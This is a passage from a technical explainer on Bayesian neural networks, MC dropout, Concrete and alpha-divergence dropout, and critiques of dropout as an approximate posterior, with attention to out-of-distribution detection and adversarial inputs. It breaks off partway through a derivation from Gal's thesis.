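# Dropout and stochastic gradient MCMC as approximate Bayesian inference: uncertainty for adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution detection

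## What is a Bayesian neural network, and what is its uncertainty for?

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, whereas an ordinary network has one fixed value for each. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and the distribution gives more probability to those that fit better. To make a prediction, one draws several networks from the distribution and averages their outputs. Disagreement among the outputs for an input suggests that the training data did not determine the answer, and that a person or a backup system should perhaps take over.

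In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) trace Bayesian neural networks to work by David MacKay and Radford Neal in the first half of the 1990s. Nobody can compute the exact distribution over the weights of a network of useful size, so practitioners approximate it. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units of the network. Leaving it on at prediction time gives the approximation that takes the least computation. Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo takes more. It adds noise to training so that the weights keep moving among plausible settings instead of settling on one.

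### Confidence far from the training data

A classifier usually ends in a softmax function, which exponentiates the network's raw score for each class and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. Users tend to read the largest of these numbers as the network's confidence. Training raises the number for the right label on the training examples, but it doesn't constrain the numbers for very different inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that its average confidence was 91%.

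For one common class of networks, this behaviour follows from the architecture. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region its output is a linear function plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by an ever larger factor, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. Each class score then changes at a constant rate as the factor grows, so the lead of the class with the highest rate grows without limit and its softmax probability approaches 1. Dividing all scores by a constant "temperature", a standard remedy for overconfidence, does not prevent this because the gap still grows without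 limit.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded, so it does not apply directly to images. In the same paper's image experiments, an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, had an average confidence of 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images. Its average confidence was still 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, and 82.5% on smoothed noise. The networks in those experiments are now old, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that newer architectures are often better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is closer to the rate at which they are right. But good calibration on familiar data does not rule out confident errors once the data change.

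### Prior, likelihood, posterior and predictive distribution

Write w for all the weights together and D for the training data. The prior, p(w), is the distribution over weights that one assumes before seeing any data. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the training labels. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over weights in the light of the data:

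p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator p(D) is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and it scales the posterior so that its total probability is 1. *The Sensitivity of Variational Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters* (2025) notes that researchers often use an independent standard Gaussian as the prior for each weight. This prior expresses a mild preference for small weights and little else, and few people would defend it as a considered belief about neural networks.

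Ordinary training usually minimises the error on the training data plus a penalty on large weights. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, point out that with a Gaussian prior the result is a peak of the posterior. A standard network is thus a single point of that distribution, and the Bayesian treatment also takes the other points into account.

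It does so through the predictive distribution, the probability of a label y for a new input x after averaging over every possible setting of the weights, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) describes why the integral over the weights is hard to compute. The weights enter the likelihood through many layers of nonlinear functions, so the integral has no closed form. Summing over a grid is also infeasible. With a million weights and two trial values for each, the grid would have 2 to the power of a million points, and the posterior's mass sits in many separate regions that a coarse grid would miss. The denominator p(D) is an integral of the same kind. For any particular w, however, one can compute the product p(D | w) p(w), which is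 the height of the posterior up to an unknown constant factor, and the slope of that product. Given M networks drawn from the posterior, a plain average of their predictions approximates the integral.

Averaging does change the behaviour far from the data, at least in theory. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed two-class ReLU networks with a Gaussian distribution over the weights. To a good approximation, the averaged prediction is the ordinary one with its score m replaced by

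m / √(1 + πv/8)

where v is the variance of the score across the sampled networks. As the input moves away from the data, m grows in proportion to the distance and v in proportion to its square. The square root therefore grows as fast as m, the ratio levels off, and confidence stays below 1. A Gaussian over the last layer alone is enough for this. Below 1 need not mean low, however. In a follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), the same three researchers observed that the plateau can still be too high. They added a component to the network whose variance grows with the cube of the distance, which is fast enough for confidence to fall all the way to a coin flip.

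### Fitting a distribution or sampling from it

Variational inference replaces the posterior with the best-fitting member of a simple family of distributions, for instance one independent Gaussian per weight. "Best-fitting" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior, a measure of how poorly one distribution stands in for another. The unknown p(D) enters that divergence only as a constant, so one can ignore it and choose the approximation q that maximises

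∫ q(w) log p(D | w) dw − KL(q ‖ p(w))

The first term rewards networks that fit the training labels, and the second penalises a q that is far from the prior. This replaces an intractable integral with an optimisation problem, which deep learning software handles well. The drawback is that q can only take the shapes its family allows. Gillis and Trappenberg write that in practice q tends to settle around one of the posterior's many peaks and so understates the uncertainty. MC dropout runs a dropout-trained network several times with dropout still on, and its inventors interpret it as a form of variational inference.

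Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) instead samples from the posterior by taking a random walk through the space of weights. In the long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is an MCMC method that moves the weights like a particle sliding over a surface shaped by the posterior, using the full dataset at each step. One sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the data, and Izmailov and colleagues spread the work over 512 specialised processors. HMC therefore serves as a reference for small networks rather than a practical method. Stochastic gradient MCMC reduces the computation by using only a small batch of the data at each step.

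The main competitor to both routes is the deep ensemble, which doesn't use a prior. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) defined it in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* as several networks trained separately from different random starts, with their predicted probabilities averaged. They recommended five networks and offered the method as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks, though other researchers have since interpreted it as a rough sample of the posterior's separate peaks.

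### Uncertainty from the data and uncertainty about the model

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, the right forecast for a fair coin stays at 50/50 however many tosses someone has watched. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which network is right, and on the usual account more data would reduce it. A digit classifier should have aleatoric uncertainty about a blurred digit that could be a 1 or a 7, and epistemic uncertainty about a photograph of a shoe.

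The standard way to separate them uses entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is: H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A 50/50 prediction between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain prediction has 0. The entropy of the averaged prediction, called predictive entropy, measures total uncertainty. Averaging the entropies of the individual networks gives the aleatoric part. The difference is the mutual information between the label and the weights, and it measures how far the networks disagree:

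mutual information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Two sampled networks and two classes are enough to see it work.

| Network A | Network B | Predictive entropy (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 70/30 | 30/70 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

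In the first three cases the averaged prediction is 50/50, so predictive entropy is 1 bit and does not distinguish them. When both networks give 50/50, their predictions agree that the input is ambiguous, and mutual information is 0. When one gives 99/1 and the other 1/99, each has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, and the remaining 0.92 bits are mutual information, which measures their disagreement. The 70/30 case shows a weakness of this measure, which is small even though the two networks favour opposite classes, because each prediction has high entropy. When both networks give 99/1, both measures are low, whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

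Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, show that mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes or the number of sampled networks, whichever number is smaller. With two networks, it is therefore at most 1 bit, even with a thousand classes, and estimates from few samples tend to be too low. In their experiments on small image datasets, with ensembles and MC dropout, mutual information fell to about 20% of total uncertainty in the largest networks. Average entropy, supposedly the aleatoric part, was often better than mutual information at detecting classes absent from training.

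Some critics question the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty itself. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a "modeling convention", since the same variability can fall under either heading depending on the model one chooses. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the definition of epistemic uncertainty as reducible, and cites work showing that a large network's weights can stay uncertain even when the data fully determine the function it computes. According to *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance, and existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty perform almost at random when the labels are truly ambiguous. Mutual information is best treated as a measure of disagreement, which may not reflect ignorance in a given case.

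### Three kinds of bad input, and how to score a detector

Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different distribution than the training data, and often contain things absent from the training data. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht et al., 2021), a survey of safety methods, gives the example of a self-driving car that encounters a carnival or a cycling race. No training set can cover every such situation. When the right answer is not among the model's classes, the only good response is to flag the input.

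Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the correct labels unchanged, such as fog, a new camera, or a different hospital imaging protocol. (Many authors use the term more loosely for any change of distribution.) A pedestrian in fog is still a pedestrian, so the model should still classify correctly, and if its accuracy falls, its confidence should fall to match.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the model err, often by changes too small for a person to notice. Attack algorithms use the network's gradients to find the alteration. A defence can try to keep the classification correct, in which case it is measured by robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly after an attack of a stated strength. It can also try to detect the tampering, which resembles OOD detection except that an attacker designed the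 input.

Researchers usually evaluate detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random bad input above a random good one, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. Suppose three familiar images have uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones have 0.5 and 0.9. The unfamiliar image has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain that accuracy is misleading when bad inputs are rare, because a detector that never flags an input is almost always right.

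AUROC depends only on how the inputs are ranked, so inaccurate confidence values can still detect unfamiliar inputs fairly well. Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 72% on unrelated scenes, but its confidence still separated those scenes from its own test images with an AUROC of 95%. Any Bayesian method has to beat this baseline, which an ordinary network already provides. A detector can also have a respectable AUROC and be too weak to rely on. In the house-number test by Hein and colleagues, ordinary confidence reached an AUROC of 85%, but a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

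### The expectation behind the method

The case for sampling networks is that their predictions should differ more on inputs far from the training data. Every plausible network has to reproduce roughly the same labels near the training examples, but further away the data no longer force the networks to agree. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates this with a model trained on one stretch of a sine wave. Outside that stretch, the model's predictions go wrong and its uncertainty grows. Smith and Gal hope the same will hold for tampered images, hypothesizing that an adversarial change pushes an image off the set of natural ones and into a region where the model is extrapolating.

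Results on real images are more mixed. The same lecture notes show an MC dropout network that was trained on digits and gives very low uncertainty to some pictures of clothing. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues wrote that the quality of the uncertainty depends on how closely the approximation matches the posterior and whether the prior is sensible. They warned that even exact averaging carries no guarantee when the data shift. Neither condition accounts for an attacker, who can search for an input to which all the sampled networks give the same wrong answer.

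## How does dropout at test time act as an approximate posterior?

Dropout was introduced to reduce overfitting, in which a large network fits patterns in its training data that do not recur in new data. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, switched off each hidden unit with probability 0.5 every time a training example passed through the network. Each unit therefore had to learn something useful without relying on particular other units to correct its mistakes. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the best published result for an ordinary network without extra tricks was 160 errors on 10,000 test images. Dropout cut this to about 130, and to about 110 when they also dropped a random 20% of the pixels.

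Each random choice of units leaves a smaller network, and a network with n units contains 2ⁿ of these, all sharing the same weights. At test time, ordinary dropout does not sample them. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, describe the usual shortcut, which keeps all the units and multiplies each unit's outgoing weights by p, the probability of keeping that unit during training. Each unit then passes on the same average signal as before, and a single pass stands in for the average over all the smaller networks. (Papers differ on notation. Here p is always the probability of keeping a unit, and the dropout rate is 1 − p.)

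Hinton and colleagues, who invented dropout, distinguished this average from Bayesian averaging because dropout gives all the smaller networks equal weight, while Bayesian averaging weights each network by its posterior probability. Srivastava and colleagues called the Bayesian way "the more correct approach" and compared the two on a small genetics dataset. A Bayesian neural network scored 623 bits, a dropout network 567 and a standard network 440, where higher is better. Two years later, Gal and Ghahramani (2016) argued in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that dropout training already fits an approximate posterior, and that the smaller networks are samples from it.

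### The distribution that dropout defines

Let M be the trained weight matrix of one layer. Column j of M holds the weights leaving unit j of the layer below. Dropping unit j has the same effect as setting column j to zero, so one can write the weights that a dropout pass uses as

W = M · diag(z), where each zⱼ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise

Here diag(z) is a diagonal matrix with the random zeros and ones on its diagonal. The randomness is now in the weights instead of the units. Doing this for every layer gives a probability distribution over all the network's weights, which is the q of variational inference. Sampling from q needs no extra procedure, because an ordinary forward pass with dropout on already uses one sample.

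The family of approximate posteriors is narrow. Every network drawn from q is the same trained network with some columns of its weight matrices set to zero, and each zeroed column removes all the weights leaving one unit. With p fixed in advance, training can adjust only M.

### From the variational objective to the dropout loss

Variational inference chooses M to minimise the negative of the criterion given earlier:

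−∫ q(w) log p(D | w) dw + KL(q ‖ p(w))

The first term, the data fit, is a sum over the N training examples, with an integral for each example that averages over every possible mask. Gal and Ghahramani estimate that average with a single random mask per example. The estimate is noisy but unbiased, which is all that stochastic gradient descent requires. The result is the same loss that dropout training computes from one dropout pass. For class labels, this is the usual cross-entropy. For regression, they assume Gaussian noise with precision τ (one over the noise variance), and the loss is τ/2 times the squared error, plus a constant.

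The second term, the divergence from the prior, takes more work. Suppose the prior on each weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/l². The number l is the prior length-scale, and a small l allows large weights and therefore functions that change quickly. The divergence has two parts, one from the prior density and one from the entropy of q. The prior part is easy. Each weight equals its entry in M with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected square is p times the squared entry, and the prior contributes

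(p l² / 2) ‖M‖²

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This is weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights.

The entropy term has to be approximated because the exact dropout distribution puts all its probability on isolated points, which gives it an infinite divergence from a smooth prior. In their appendix, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) replace each point with a very narrow Gaussian of standard deviation σ. Each column of W then comes from a Gaussian centred on the corresponding column of M with probability p, and from one centred on zero otherwise. The entropy of this mixture has no closed form, so they assume that the layer has many units and that the centres are normally distributed. The two Gaussians then barely overlap, and the entropy depends on σ and p but not on M.

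Finally, they fix σ at a value so small, such as 10⁻³³, that a computer in effect treats the samples as exactly zero or exactly M. The divergence grows without limit as σ approaches zero, but at any fixed σ the term that causes this growth is a constant that does not affect which M is best. They therefore drop it, a step that later critics attacked.

What remains, after division by τN, is

(1/N) Σ E(yₙ, ŷₙ) + (p l² / 2τN) ‖M‖²

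where E is the ordinary loss of one dropout pass on example n. There is one such penalty for each layer, and a similar one on the biases. This has the same form as the loss that practitioners already minimise when they train with dropout and weight decay. If λ is the weight-decay coefficient, matching the two penalties gives

τ = p l² / (2Nλ)

For example, with a keep probability of 0.9, a length-scale of 1, 1,000 training examples and a weight decay of 0.0001, τ = 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, so the implied noise has a standard deviation of about 0.47. Doubling the dataset without changing λ or l halves τ, which implicitly doubles the assumed noise variance. In classification, τ is 1, and the weight decay determines the length-scale of the prior instead.

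The equivalence requires dropout before every weight layer. Many networks use it only near the output. Gal and Ghahramani describe these networks as a mixture of Bayesian layers and layers whose weights are single best estimates. Such a network does not represent uncertainty in the weights of the layers without dropout.

### What the link to Gaussian processes adds

Gal and Ghahramani present dropout primarily as an approximation to a deep Gaussian process, and secondarily as one to a Bayesian neural network. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its covariance function specifies how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one such random function into the next.

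The derivation starts with a Gaussian process whose covariance function is an average over infinitely many random hidden units. Replacing that average with one over K random units turns the Gaussian process into a network with one hidden layer of K units and Gaussian weights in its output layer. Stacking these networks gives a deep network, and variational inference over its weights proceeds as above. Gal and Ghahramani note that the same algebra can be read as variational inference in a Bayesian neural network, without the Gaussian process.

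The link to Gaussian processes explains how a network's design shapes its uncertainty. The type of unit and the strength of the weight decay together correspond to a covariance function, which is an assumption about which functions are plausible. With ReLU units, the uncertainty keeps growing away from the data, while with tanh units, which saturate, it stays bounded. The same appendix warns that dropout uncertainty is not calibrated, because Gaussian process uncertainty is not calibrated either. A standard deviation of 5 may be extreme for one model and small for another, so the appendix suggests comparing each new uncertainty with those on the training set.

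### The algorithm at test time

To make a prediction for an input x, one proceeds as follows.

1. Put the network in its normal prediction mode, but leave the dropout layers on.
2. Run x through the network T times with fresh random masks, and record the outputs ŷ₁ to ŷ_T.
3. Average the outputs to get the prediction.
4. Compute their spread to get the uncertainty.

For regression with a single output, the formulas are

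mean ≈ (1/T) Σ ŷₜ

variance ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σ ŷₜ² − mean²

The 1/τ term is the aleatoric uncertainty, or noise in the data, and is the same for every input. The rest of the predictive variance is the variance among the passes, which represents epistemic uncertainty. For classification, one averages the softmax probabilities over the T passes and computes the predictive entropy and mutual information defined earlier. Gal and Ghahramani caution that the mean and variance only partly describe the predictive distribution, which they expect to have many peaks.

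### A network with two hidden units

Suppose two hidden units contribute 2 and 1 to the output for some input. Dropout keeps each with probability 0.5, without rescaling. The output is 0 if it drops both, 1 if it keeps only the second, 2 if it keeps only the first, and 3 if it keeps both. These outcomes are equally likely, so the mean is 1.5. The mean of the squares is (0 + 1 + 4 + 9) / 4 = 3.5, so the variance is 3.5 − 1.5² = 1.25.

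The same calculation works for any number of units that feed a linear output. If unit i contributes cᵢ and the masks are independent, then

variance = p(1 − p) Σ cᵢ²

which gives 0.25 × (4 + 1) = 1.25 here. Most software divides the surviving contributions by p to keep the average output unchanged. The mean then becomes 3, the output of the full network, and the factor p(1 − p) becomes (1 − p)/p, so the variance is 5. With masks in several layers, the random changes pass through nonlinear units and no such simple formula holds, which is why one samples.

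By this formula, the variance is high when an answer depends on a few strong units, or on large contributions that cancel. Thirty units contributing 0.1 each give the same mean as the pair above, but a variance of only 0.075, because no single unit matters much. Two units that contribute 5 and −5 have a mean of 0 and a variance of 12.5. If an unusual input makes every contribution ten times larger, the standard deviation is ten times larger too, which is how ReLU networks produce uncertainty that increases far from the data. But an input that activates the units only weakly gets a low variance, however unfamiliar it is.

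### The original experiments

Gal and Ghahramani first tried the method on extrapolation. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, and tested their predictions well beyond the training period. None of the networks continued the seasonal cycle. For a point far from the data, ordinary dropout confidently predicted a nonsensical value. MC dropout with ReLU units also had the wrong mean, but its uncertainty had increased. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots, but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate.

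For classification, they showed LeNet, a small convolutional network for reading digits, 12 images of a 1 at increasing angles of rotation. They applied dropout only before the last layer, at a rate of 0.5, and ran 100 passes per image. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. For the images in the middle, the scores of the competing classes overlapped, and the softmax output for a class could vary from nearly 0 to nearly 1 between passes. One pass could therefore classify an image as a 5 with high confidence when the next would not. This example covers only one digit, though, and doesn't measure how often the method would catch misread images.

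Gal and Ghahramani compared MC dropout on ten regression datasets with an earlier variational method by Alex Graves and with José Miguel Hernández-Lobato and Ryan Adams's probabilistic backpropagation, which also fits a distribution over the weights. They used small networks, with 50 hidden units, and very low dropout rates of 0.05 and 0.005. The table shows results for five of the datasets. The error is the root-mean-square error on test data, and lower is better. The log-likelihood is higher, and better, when the model gives high probability to the true values, so both overconfidence and needless doubt reduce it.

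| Dataset | Error: Graves | Error: prob. backprop. | Error: dropout | Log-lik.: Graves | Log-lik.: prob. backprop. | Log-lik.: dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | 4.32 | 3.01 | 2.97 | −2.90 | −2.57 | −2.46 |
| Concrete Strength | 7.19 | 5.67 | 5.23 | −3.39 | −3.16 | −3.04 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Protein Structure | 4.84 | 4.73 | 4.36 | −2.99 | −2.97 | −2.89 |
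| Yacht Hydrodynamics | 6.89 | 1.02 | 1.11 | −3.43 | −1.63 | −1.55 |

Dropout had the best log-likelihood on all ten datasets. It had the lowest error on seven, tied on two at the printed precision, and did worse than probabilistic backpropagation on Yacht. Some of the improvements are small; on Boston Housing, for instance, the difference in error is well within the standard errors of about 0.19.

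It is also hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the sampled masks. On Boston Housing, dropout reduced the error from 3.07 to 2.97 and raised the log-likelihood from −2.59 to −2.46, compared with the same network at a dropout rate of zero. Training the dropout network ten times longer reduced the error further to 2.80, a larger improvement than dropout had made. Gal and Ghahramani also chose τ by searching for the value with the best log-likelihood on validation data, so much of a good score can come from a well-chosen noise level that is the same for every input. The test data were random subsets of the same datasets, so the benchmarks do not test whether the uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs.

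A last experiment used the uncertainty to guide exploration in reinforcement learning. Before each move, a simulated agent ran a single dropout pass and took the action that this sampled network rated best, a strategy called Thompson sampling. After an initial period of random moves, its average reward passed 1 within 25 batches of training. The usual strategy, which mostly takes the action rated best and sometimes a random one, took 175 batches.

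### Why the method is cheap

If a network already uses dropout, MC dropout needs no new training, and it doesn't change the architecture or the loss. It stores one set of weights, while a deep ensemble of five networks stores five, and variational methods that fit a separate Gaussian to each weight double the number of parameters by storing a mean and a variance. The only extra work is at prediction time, when the network runs T times instead of once. The passes are independent, so they can run at the same time, as Gal and Ghahramani note. On a machine with spare capacity, this takes no longer than one pass, though the total computation is still T times larger. If dropout acts only before the last layer, as in the rotated-digit experiment, the network can compute the earlier layers once and repeat only the dropout and the last layer.

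The number of passes needed, T, depends on the precision required, because the random error of the mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. In the two-unit example, the standard error is 0.35 with 10 passes and 0.11 with 100. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), a study of brain-tumour classification, varied T from 10 to 100 and the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.6, and treated T as sufficient once further passes hardly changed the average uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that imitate car-crash simulations, used 50 passes.

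MC dropout is easy to set up, but recent work treats its repeated forward passes as the bottleneck when it runs. Valdenegro-Toro classes it as computationally demanding because of these passes, but adds that sampling methods usually give better uncertainty estimates than methods that do not sample. *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning* (2026) notes that the passes slow down large models especially, so MC dropout shares some of the problems of full Bayesian networks. *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) develops estimators that compute the same means and variances with less computation.

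### Learning the dropout rate

The derivation takes the dropout rate as given, but the uncertainty depends on it directly. In the two-unit example, keeping each unit with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5 reduces the variance from 1.25 to 0.45, with the same weights and data. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) points out that a network with a fixed rate can lower its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and it cannot shrink them far without fitting the data badly. Searching for a good rate by trial and error means training a network for each candidate, and if each layer has its own rate, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of layers.

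Their alternative is to learn the rates by gradient descent along with the weights. This requires bringing back a term that the original derivation could ignore as a constant. Write r = 1 − p for the dropout rate of a layer and K for the number of units it can drop. The divergence from the prior then contains the term

−K H(r), where H(r) = −r log r − (1 − r) log(1 − r)

The entropy H(r) is largest at r = 0.5, so this term pushes the dropout rate towards 0.5, more strongly in wide layers. The data-fit term pushes the rate down because random masks make the training examples harder to fit. It is a sum over all the examples, so it dominates as the dataset grows, and the rate falls towards zero, as it should if it reflects epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks with more data.

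One obstacle remains, which is that a mask of zeros and ones jumps as the rate changes and so has no useful gradient. Gal and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation called the Concrete distribution. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute

z̃ = sigmoid( [log r − log(1 − r) + log u − log(1 − u)] / t )

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the interval from 0 to 1, and t is a small temperature, 0.1 in their code. The value z̃ says how far to drop the unit. With r = 0.2, a draw of u = 0.9 gives 0.9997, which in effect drops the unit, and u = 0.5 gives about one millionth, which keeps it. Since z̃ changes smoothly with r, gradient descent can adjust r.

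In a test on artificial data, the learned dropout rates started near 0.5 with 10 training points and fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. On MNIST, the method matched the 98.6% accuracy of hand-tuned dropout. On CamVid, a dataset of road scenes where the network labels every pixel, a network without dropout scored 65.8 on a measure of overlap with the correct labels. Hand-tuned dropout scored 67.1 with a single pass and 67.2 with MC sampling, while learned rates scored 67.2 and 67.4. Most of the gain came from training with dropout, and sampling at test time and learning the rates added little. Gal and colleagues also report that learning the rates improved calibration, and it saves the time of a manual search. In the networks for MNIST and the small regression datasets, the first layer's rate fell to essentially zero, which leaves almost no uncertainty about that layer's weights.

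### Changing the divergence

*Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (Li and Gal, 2017) addresses a different weakness. Variational inference minimises a KL divergence that penalises q for giving probability to networks that the posterior rules out, but not for missing networks that the posterior allows. This helps explain why variational inference understates uncertainty, and Li and Gal write that dropout can understate it severely. They replace the KL divergence with a family of divergences indexed by a number α. The family approaches the usual objective as α approaches 0, and at α = 1 it gives the reverse KL divergence, which penalises q for missing parts of the posterior.

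In practice, only the training loss changes. For each training example, one runs K dropout passes and records the probability pₖ that each gives to the correct label. The loss, apart from weight decay, is

−(1/α) log [ (1/K) Σ pₖ^α ]

Suppose the correct label gets probability 0.9 in one pass and 0.1 in another. As α approaches 0, the loss becomes the average of the two log losses, which is 1.20. At α = 1, it is the log loss of the average probability, which is 0.69. If both passes give 0.5, the loss is 0.69 in either case. Ordinary dropout training therefore penalises differences between masks' predictions even when the average prediction is the same, while training with α = 1 does not. With one pass per example, the new loss reduces to the ordinary dropout loss for any α.

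On the regression benchmarks, values of α above 0 clearly improved the log-likelihood and left the error about the same, and α = 0.5 worked well overall. On some datasets, the best dropout model matched HMC. On MNIST, α = 0.5 gave the best accuracy in a fully connected network, but in a convolutional network α = 0 did about as well as α = 0.5 and better than α = 1. Li and Gal also tested the method on adversarial images, and the first results were encouraging.

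The method loses some of its original convenience in exchange for these gains, because it requires training a new network with several passes per training example. In a timing test on MNIST with α = 1, training with one pass and with ten both reached a test log-likelihood of −600 within 1,000 seconds. Ten passes went on to reach −500 after 3,000 seconds, and a hundred passes took much longer to reach the same value. The new objective also does not change the approximating family, so every sampled network is still the trained network with some units removed.

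## How far is the dropout distribution from the true posterior?

Critics have raised four objections to calling the dropout distribution an approximate posterior. The spread of its predictions need not shrink as data accumulate. The divergence that training is supposed to minimise is infinite. The random masks seem to belong to a different model from the one whose posterior the user wants. In a network with one hidden layer, the uncertainty cannot rise in a gap between two groups of data. The objection about infinite divergence has a good mathematical answer, but the others have partial answers at best. In small regression problems, where researchers can compute something close to the exact posterior, the dropout distribution looks quite different from it.

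### A spread that does not depend on the amount of data

Ian Osband raised the first objection in a 2016 workshop paper, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. His example is about the simplest network possible. It has no inputs, and its K units add up their weights to predict a single number, such as the average of some measurements. When one trains it with dropout and squared error, all the weights converge to the same value w, and the variance formula from the two-unit example gives a variance of p(1 − p)Kw². Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected a mistake in Osband's solution for w. If the measurements have the average ȳ, the trained network has

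w = ȳ / (Kp + 1 − p)

variance = K p(1 − p) ȳ² / (Kp + 1 − p)²

The variance depends only on the dropout rate, the size of the network and the average, not on the number of measurements or their scatter.

To check this, Verdoja and Kyrki trained a network of 500 units on 3,200 values with an average of 10. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the formula gives a variance of 0.050. They measured 0.058 when the values had a standard deviation of 1, and 0.076 when it was 10. Under a weak prior, the exact posterior variance of an average is the noise variance divided by the number of values, which is about 0.0003 for the cleaner data and 0.03 for the noisier data. Dropout therefore gives far too much uncertainty for the cleaner data and roughly the right amount for the noisier data. The rough match is a coincidence, because raising the dropout rate to 0.5 increases the theoretical variance fourfold, to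 0.199, with no change in the data.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proved in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that, for any architecture with a fixed dropout rate and weight decay, training on two copies of every example gives exactly the same dropout distribution as training on one. They call this result "somewhat contrived", but it shows that the distribution does not reflect how much evidence there is. They also considered an agent that uses Thompson sampling with dropout to choose repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which pays out slightly more often. At every step, the dropout mask has some fixed chance of switching off all the units behind the estimate for the better machine. The agent therefore keeps choosing the worse machine at some minimum rate however long it plays, whereas an agent with a reasonable posterior would make that mistake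 less and less often. Gal and Ghahramani's simulated agent learned quickly with the same strategy, but their experiment covered early learning and this result concerns the long run.

One reply is that these arguments wrongly hold the weight decay λ fixed. For a given prior and noise level, the matching condition τ = pl²/(2Nλ) requires λ to fall as the number of examples N rises. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) make this point in a footnote in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*. It answers the theorem about duplicated data but not the objection behind it, because in the network without inputs the standard deviation is the mean multiplied by √((1 − p)/(Kp)) whatever the weight decay, and the variance formula above already assumes no weight decay.

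The better reply is to let the dropout rate change. In *Deep Insights*, a chapter of his 2016 doctoral thesis, Yarin Gal proved for linear regression that the best dropout rate goes to zero as the data become unlimited, so that the approximate posterior shrinks to a point as it should. The argument is short when there is one input x and one weight. Let a, b and s be the averages of y², xy and x² over the data. With the best weight for each p, the training objective per example approaches

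a − p b²/s

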